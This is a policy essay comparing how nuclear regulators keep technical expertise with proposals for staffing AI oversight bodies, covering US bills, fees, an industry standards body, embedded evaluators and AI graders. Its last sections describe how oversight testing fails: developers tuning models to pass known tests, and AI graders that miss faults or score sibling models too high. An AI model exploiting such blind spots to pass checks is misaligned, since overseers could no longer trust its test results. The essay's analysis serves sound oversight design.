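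The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began placing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in 1978 and expanded the program after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each plant normally has at least two. They have offices on the site and can go almost anywhere without notice, so they see routine operations as well as planned inspections. Specialists from regional offices visit to inspect areas such as fire protection.

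The NRC usually moves resident inspectors after seven years at a site to keep them from becoming too close to its managers. Unlike NISA's officials, they move to similar work at another plant, where they can still use their knowledge. Rotation can therefore protect independence without destroying expertise if staff continue to work in the same field when they change sites.

New inspectors take about two years to qualify. They study reactor technology, practise on full-size control room simulators and accompany experienced colleagues, then take an oral examination. The Minerals Management Service had no comparable programme for its offshore inspectors.

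The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident even though the NRC had resident inspectors there and engineers who suspected cracks. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of 2001, but the agency's managers let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the company's costs had strongly influenced the delay.

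### More than eight departures for every recruit

Even before 2025, the NRC's staff had fallen from about 4,000 around 2010 to about 2,800, after an expected wave of new reactors was not built. It was also missing its recruitment targets and struggling to replace an ageing workforce, according to Government Executive (2025).

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order to reform the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The order called for a wholesale revision of the commission's rules, faster licensing and staff cuts, though it allowed more staff in areas such as new reactors. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. By law, a president may remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned in July. Axios (2025) also reported that the commission had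 taken in a staff member from DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Human Capital and Equal Employment Opportunity* (2026) reports that 510 permanent employees left between 1 January 2025 and 19 April 2026, not counting the inspector general's office, and 59 joined. If the agency started with about 2,800 people, it lost about 18% of them.

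Two-thirds of the 510 who left retired. Many retirements were likely anyway because the workforce was older, and 112 people took the administration's offer of paid leave followed by resignation, so it is impossible to say how many left because of the order or the dismissal. But the hiring freeze, which lasted until January 2026, stopped the agency from replacing most of them and left retiring experts with fewer successors to teach. The agency's head of personnel said the loss of senior leaders had created a "knowledge vacuum". Managers received toolkits to help them collect departing colleagues' knowledge.

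Two years before such losses, the NRC could not tell, across the whole agency, who had completed a particular technical qualification. It has since combined the records of more than 80 programmes, which will help managers find the experts who remain. But qualification records don't show whether someone remembers why the agency rejected a particular safety argument years ago.

### Faster licences and fewer inspections

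By May 2026 the worst of the disruption seemed to have passed. The commission had five members again and had chosen another 56 permanent recruits and returning staff. One commissioner told senators the agency was looking for about 80 more people, mostly from outside. Even if the two groups do not overlap and everyone arrives, they would replace less than a third of the net loss. The administration now says the NRC will have to grow, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says*.

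Licensing has sped up so far. At the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), senators from both parties praised the agency for finishing major reviews early. It had renewed one plant's licence in under 12 months, its fastest renewal ever, and issued the first permit in over 40 years for a commercial reactor not cooled by ordinary water.

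These results are evidence against the claim that the NRC can no longer do its work, but experienced staff did much of that work before they left. Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the agency had been handling advanced reactors almost one at a time and might struggle if several applications arrived together. He was unsure that it had the right skills for some of the new designs. The agency's proposed budget for 2027 was nearly $80 million lower than the year before.

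Part of the saving comes from inspections. In February, NRC staff proposed cutting the hours of direct inspection at a typical plant by 38%, and security inspections by about half, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The committee's chair said in May that the commission had since revised its main inspection programme. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, argued that the changes reflected the industry's high level of safety. American plants have a much better record than in the 1980s, but engineers also learn what a well-run plant looks like by inspecting plants, so fewer hours will give new inspectors less practice just as they replace the old ones.

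Who directs the agency's experts is also in dispute. The NRC is rewriting its rules under a steering committee of its executive director, its general counsel and someone on loan to the agency. No commissioner attends. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that Energy Department officials take part in a steering board that carries out the president's order. The department promotes nuclear power, a role Congress separated from regulation in 1975.

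Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, called the committee a possible "shadow commission". Nieh rejected this, saying that the committee only manages the project and that commissioners may vote against its proposals. The commission has stopped publishing its votes on these rules, so it is hard to check whether they do. The NRC's inspector general listed protecting "regulatory integrity" during the reforms first among the agency's challenges (NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025)).

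The NRC scheduled a reorganisation for 15 June that includes a new office for advanced reactors and another under a chief reactor inspector, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reorganization update* (2026). A central inspection office could make standards more consistent between regions and, if it has enough inspectors, keep them from being moved into licensing work.

### Good design, or a technology that changes slowly?

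All these bodies regulated a technology that changes slowly. Most of the world's power reactors are pressurized-water or boiling-water designs, as they were in the 1970s, and a plant can run for 60 years or more. An engineer who learned in 1990 how such a plant fails could still use some of that knowledge in 2020.

Slow technological change cannot fully explain why some nuclear regulators kept their expertise. NISA regulated much the same kind of reactor as the NRC, yet its inspectors had far less training. Britain's inspectorate ran short of people while the reactors it regulated hardly changed. A slow industry can even cause a shortage. Leftly quotes a union source who called the ageing of Britain's inspectors "entirely predictable", since the country had not opened a new nuclear station for almost 20 years and had trained few new engineers.

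A simple model separates the two influences. Suppose each employee gains one unit of useful knowledge a year, a share d of that knowledge goes out of date each year, and a share q of the staff leaves and is replaced by beginners. The average employee's knowledge K settles where the yearly gain equals the yearly loss:

1 = (q + d) × K, so K = 1/(q + d)

The table uses invented percentages to compare a technology in which 3% of knowledge goes out of date each year with one in which 50% does.

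| Staff who leave each year | Slow technology (d = 3%) | Fast technology (d = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (a new post every two and a half years) | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 1.8 |

Halving turnover from 10% to 5% raises the average employee's knowledge by 63% with the slow-changing technology, but by only 9% with the fast-changing one. A body such as Naval Reactors gets much of its advantage from keeping people for decades, and such long careers would be worth less in a field where methods change every year. Ending very rapid rotation helps in both cases.

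Details of a particular design may be out of date within months, but the ability to find weak points in a safety argument lasts much longer, as does knowledge of which companies tend to leave things out. Regulators of a fast-changing technology would still benefit from long-serving staff for those tasks, though they would need other people, or regular retraining, to keep up with the technology.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison often point out that AI develops faster and less predictably than nuclear technology, has many more uses and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that these differences can help show which nuclear policies would fail if governments applied them to AI.

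The most transferable designs are probably those that do not depend on a stable technology. Freedom to set pay, a formal qualification, access to the site and an employer separate from the ministry that promotes the technology would all be useful in a field that changes quickly. Their value is also easier to see in the nuclear cases, because Britain's pay problem and Japan's inspection problem both eased after specific changes. The eight-year term and lifelong careers at Naval Reactors are harder to judge, because Naval Reactors has always had a single committed customer.

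None of these designs fully protects a regulator from its own government. The NRC had fee funding, fixed terms, a legal limit on dismissals and half a century of staff training, and still lost nearly a fifth of its staff in 16 months. It now has to learn about reactors cooled by sodium, gas or molten salt, and find out how much of its remaining staff's experience applies to them.

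## Proposals for keeping expertise in AI oversight

Knowledge of frontier AI models goes out of date far faster than knowledge of nuclear reactors, and some experts on these models can earn over a million dollars a year at the companies they would oversee. Testing the models also requires a lot of computing power and, if the oversight body has no legal powers, the developer's cooperation.

Laws can go out of date as fast as skills. For several years developers improved their models mainly by using more computing power and data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and governments based rules on that pattern. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses large-scale risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Before the Act's rules for general-purpose models had taken effect, Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed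 out that developers were already improving models in another way, by letting them spend more computing power on "reasoning" while they answer, which a training threshold may miss. Officials need to follow the technology closely to notice when such a threshold stops identifying the most dangerous models.

### What a hundred specialists would cost

Hiring 100 specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost an oversight body $50 million a year, five times CAISI's appropriation for 2026. That sum is small for a leading developer. As drafted, the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill in Congress, would put its strictest duties on companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. For a company just above that threshold, $50 million is 1.5% of a year's AI spending.

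The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, argued in *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025) that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would be too expensive for the US government. That seems too pessimistic. Three hundred people at $1 million each would cost $300 million, about a fifth of the fees drug companies paid the FDA in 2025. The institute's other reason, that existing pay ceilings would probably rule out such salaries, is stronger. Even under its special authority to pay scientists more, the FDA can offer at most $400,000.

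For the first hundred specialists, law and political tolerance seem to be more limiting than money. Congress can lift a pay ceiling, as it did for the SEC, but Representative Obernolte withdrew the amendments that would have given CAISI more money and more expert posts. Politicians may also find it hard to defend paying a civil servant $500,000, which is more than the president earns.

Even with higher salaries, conflict-of-interest rules could make it hard to hire AI experts. Many hold shares or options in the companies they would oversee, and they may have to sell those holdings before they can do the work. Selling could cost a senior engineer more than a government salary would pay.

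The proposals for dealing with these problems are at very different stages:

| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI regulator set up by law in the United States | Drafted in three competing versions |
| Fees on developers | Drafted only to cover the cost of registration |
| Industry-funded standards body | Idea, with support from several company heads |
| Reserve of outside experts | Idea |
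| Secondments and fixed terms | In use at AISI and CAISI |
| Private evaluators inside companies | In use at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Government evaluators inside companies | Drafted |
| Shared testing among national institutes | In use for some models |
| AI systems as evaluators | In use for parts of the work |

### A regulator with legal powers

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

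| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Schiff | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Conditions for release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Stage | Revision of a July bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |

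None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

The original July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would have created a lot of expert work without paying for the experts. A new under secretary for AI security would have had to:

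- write rules for developers' safety plans within 180 days and review them every year;
- license private verifiers after judging their test methods, and revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete;
- review every safety incident that a developer reported, along with regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally;
- decide within 30 days whether a company had blacked out too much of a published assessment, if law officers objected.

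The bill gave the office no money and no special hiring power, and its fee on developers would cover only the cost of registering them. The Commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, for whom the bill set no fixed term. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for CAISI's director in an earlier draft law. Such an arrangement would give a director little protection in a department that replaced Collin Burns within days.

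The July bill also let the secretary act without the experts' agreement. The secretary only had to consult the under secretary before suspending a model, and could issue a first order, lasting up to 45 days, without a technical assessment. The office could raise the amount of computing power that brought a model under the law but could not lower it, so the law might have missed equally dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less.

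Giving a regulator strong powers without enough staff can make things worse. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that compulsory testing, as proposed, would bind only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A regulator that fell behind would have to either approve models after a cursory look or impose delays like those British builders have already experienced.

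Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would require the most of the government's own staff. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, and CAISI would then have to measure that improvement reliably. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim calls a very long wait given the pace of AI. But a new regulator would need much of that time to recruit. The EU AI Office took about 18 months just to appoint the head of its safety unit.

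A special hiring power would help any of these regulators, though the FDA had one and still could not hire during the 2025 freeze. Congress could go further and create a separate public corporation that sets its own pay, like Britain's nuclear regulator.

### Fees on a handful of companies

Fees could pay for the staff that the July bill left out, as they did for drug reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs. If they split $50 million in fees equally, each would pay $10 million, or 0.3% of the yearly AI spending of a company that barely meets the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion threshold.

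Each company would provide a fifth of the regulator's income, so a threat to leave the American market would put pressure on the regulator. Congress could reduce that danger by fixing the total amount owed and dividing it among the remaining companies. If one company left, the others would then pay more and the regulator's budget would not shrink. The regulator would still need permission to spend the money.

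### Hassabis's industry-funded standards body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a way round government pay scales. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, takes as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms at the industry's expense and under the SEC's supervision. The AI version would develop in stages:

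1. Money, mostly from industry, pays for leading experts and computing power. The board includes independent specialists and representatives of open-source developers.
2. The body chooses standard tests that decide which models count as frontier models.
3. Companies voluntarily share those models up to 30 days before release.
4. The body at first writes its safety tests in consultation with the companies and updates them perhaps every quarter. Later it develops secret tests of its own, so that developers cannot tune their models to pass.
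5. Once the procedure works, a frontier model has to pass before its developer can release it in the United States.

Hassabis wanted the AI watchdog he proposed to be running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that rivals including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had praised the idea.

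The obvious objection is that companies would fund the body that judges them and help write its first tests. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would prefer a federal agency like the FAA that could block releases from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting a similar offer that AI executives made to the G7 governments, if governments and civil society help set the standards and the results are enforceable. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why companies outside the United States would submit to an American body.

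Hassabis has partial answers. Once the tests became compulsory, foreign companies would have to take part to sell in the United States. The independent board members and federal supervision should limit companies' influence.

But federal supervisors would also need to understand the tests. FINRA answers to the SEC, which has thousands of staff. An AI standards body might answer to CAISI and could easily hire away CAISI's best people. The United States might then have more expert testers while its government became less able to judge their work.

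### A reserve for emergencies

The Institute for Law & AI doubts that the government will employ enough specialists to handle an emergency, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure. It proposes a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet experts from companies, universities and non-profits in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods. Members would have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists.

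Existing rules for hiring and clearing staff are too slow. Even the faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance can take more than a year. Many of the AI experts working in the United States cannot get a clearance because they are not citizens. Each hiring route also has its own limits. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff and share the cost, but not from for-profit companies. Agencies can appoint people from those companies as consultants, but consultants cannot do work that regular employees already do.

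Companies also most need these people during an emergency. If a developer lost control of a model, its engineers would know the model best, but they would also be the busiest and have the clearest conflict of interest. The institute accepts that employers may resist lending staff. The government could first call on rival companies, universities and research organisations such as RAND, though their experts would need time to understand the model.

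A reserve would not do the routine testing that might prevent an emergency, and permanent staff would still have to know whom to call and whether to trust the advice. The institute also recommends cheaper steps, such as listing the AI experts that agencies already employ and paying outside specialists a retainer to be available immediately.

### Accepting that people will leave

Some turnover may be acceptable if it keeps knowledge current, since long experience is less useful in a field where methods change every year. An oversight body could therefore hire many of its testers for short terms, as AISI does with its 24-month terms, and keep a permanent core of staff who remember past results and what each developer promised. It would have to budget for each specialist to work alongside a successor before leaving.

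Staff seconded from AI companies would bring the most current knowledge. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Congress consider opening the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to these companies, with safeguards against undue influence. The usual safeguard is to keep people away from their own employer's products. If five companies each lent two people, eight of the ten could still test any one company's models. But those eight would be studying a competitor's unreleased product shortly before returning to their own employers. Companies may refuse to share models on those terms, so universities and non-profits are probably safer sources of borrowed staff.

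### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. The company compared them to the examiners whom supervisors station inside banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

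Both companies keep some control over what the public learns. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Evaluators inside a company can question its engineers and follow a model's development, much as resident inspectors see a nuclear plant's daily operations. However, these evaluators need the company's continued agreement to stay, whereas a plant owner cannot remove the inspectors. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, calls independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wants a law that requires them everywhere. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force, SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31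 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline may increase competition for the people CAISI and AISI want to recruit.

Private evaluators also keep most of what they learn to themselves unless the law makes them share it. Under the original FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers would have reported to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could have asked for the full report and its supporting material. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry group's objection that such audits and data-sharing could endanger trade secrets.

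The developers would have hired the verifiers themselves, an arrangement that served the public badly in British fire testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports the approach, argues in comments carried by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, can keep up with AI better than fixed rules. But a market with about five large customers gives verifiers a strong reason to please them. The July bill also protected verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm except in cases of wilful misconduct, but it let the government revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous. It also required GAO to report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

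Placing six evaluators, the number METR has at Anthropic, in each of five companies would take a team of 30. At $250,000 each, they would cost $7.5 million a year, three-quarters of CAISI's 2026 appropriation. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing at this scale could be faster and more independent.

### Sharing tests between countries

National institutes could also divide up the work. One might specialise in biological risks and another in hacking, which would help small countries that cannot afford a full team. Institutes already share some work. CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3 together in July, and several institutes use AISI's Inspect software.

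Relying on a partner's tests is risky because the partner may stop sharing results. If AISI had stopped testing for a danger because CAISI covered it, a dispute like the one in September could have left Britain with no results on that danger. Governments also guard the secret knowledge behind national-security tests, and they disagree about who should lead. China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries, ITPro reports, while Hassabis wants the United States to take the first step. Institutes can share software and methods with less risk, but each still needs enough people to run the tests.

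### Using AI to test AI

AI systems can do some of the evaluators' work. With Inspect, for example, testers can have one model grade another's answers, so a small team can examine far more material than it could read itself.

The grader will make mistakes, and they can be hard to find. Suppose a test produces 10,000 transcripts, of which 50 contain a serious fault. A grader that catches 90% of the faulty transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones would pass 244 to human readers and miss five faulty ones. If it caught only half of the faulty transcripts, staff who checked a random 500 of those it had cleared would still have a 27% chance of finding no faults.

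A better check is to plant transcripts with known faults. If staff planted 40, a grader that missed half of all faults would miss about 20. This works only for kinds of fault that people already know how to write, so the body needs experts who can think of new ones.

The most capable graders are usually models from the companies being examined. A model may share blind spots with others from the same developer, or give them scores that are too high. The developer could also change or withdraw the model, which would prevent the oversight body from repeating its earlier tests. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely partly on credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. An oversight body could compare graders from rival companies, and run an openly available model on its own computers as a further check. That model would probably be less capable, and running it would require computing power and engineers.

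Automation could also deprive new evaluators of practice, as delegation did to regulators in other industries. Evaluators learn to recognize suspicious transcripts partly by reading many ordinary ones. A body could have each recruit grade several hundred transcripts by hand and compare the results with the AI grader's. This would both train the recruit and test the grader, although it would use some of the time automation saved.
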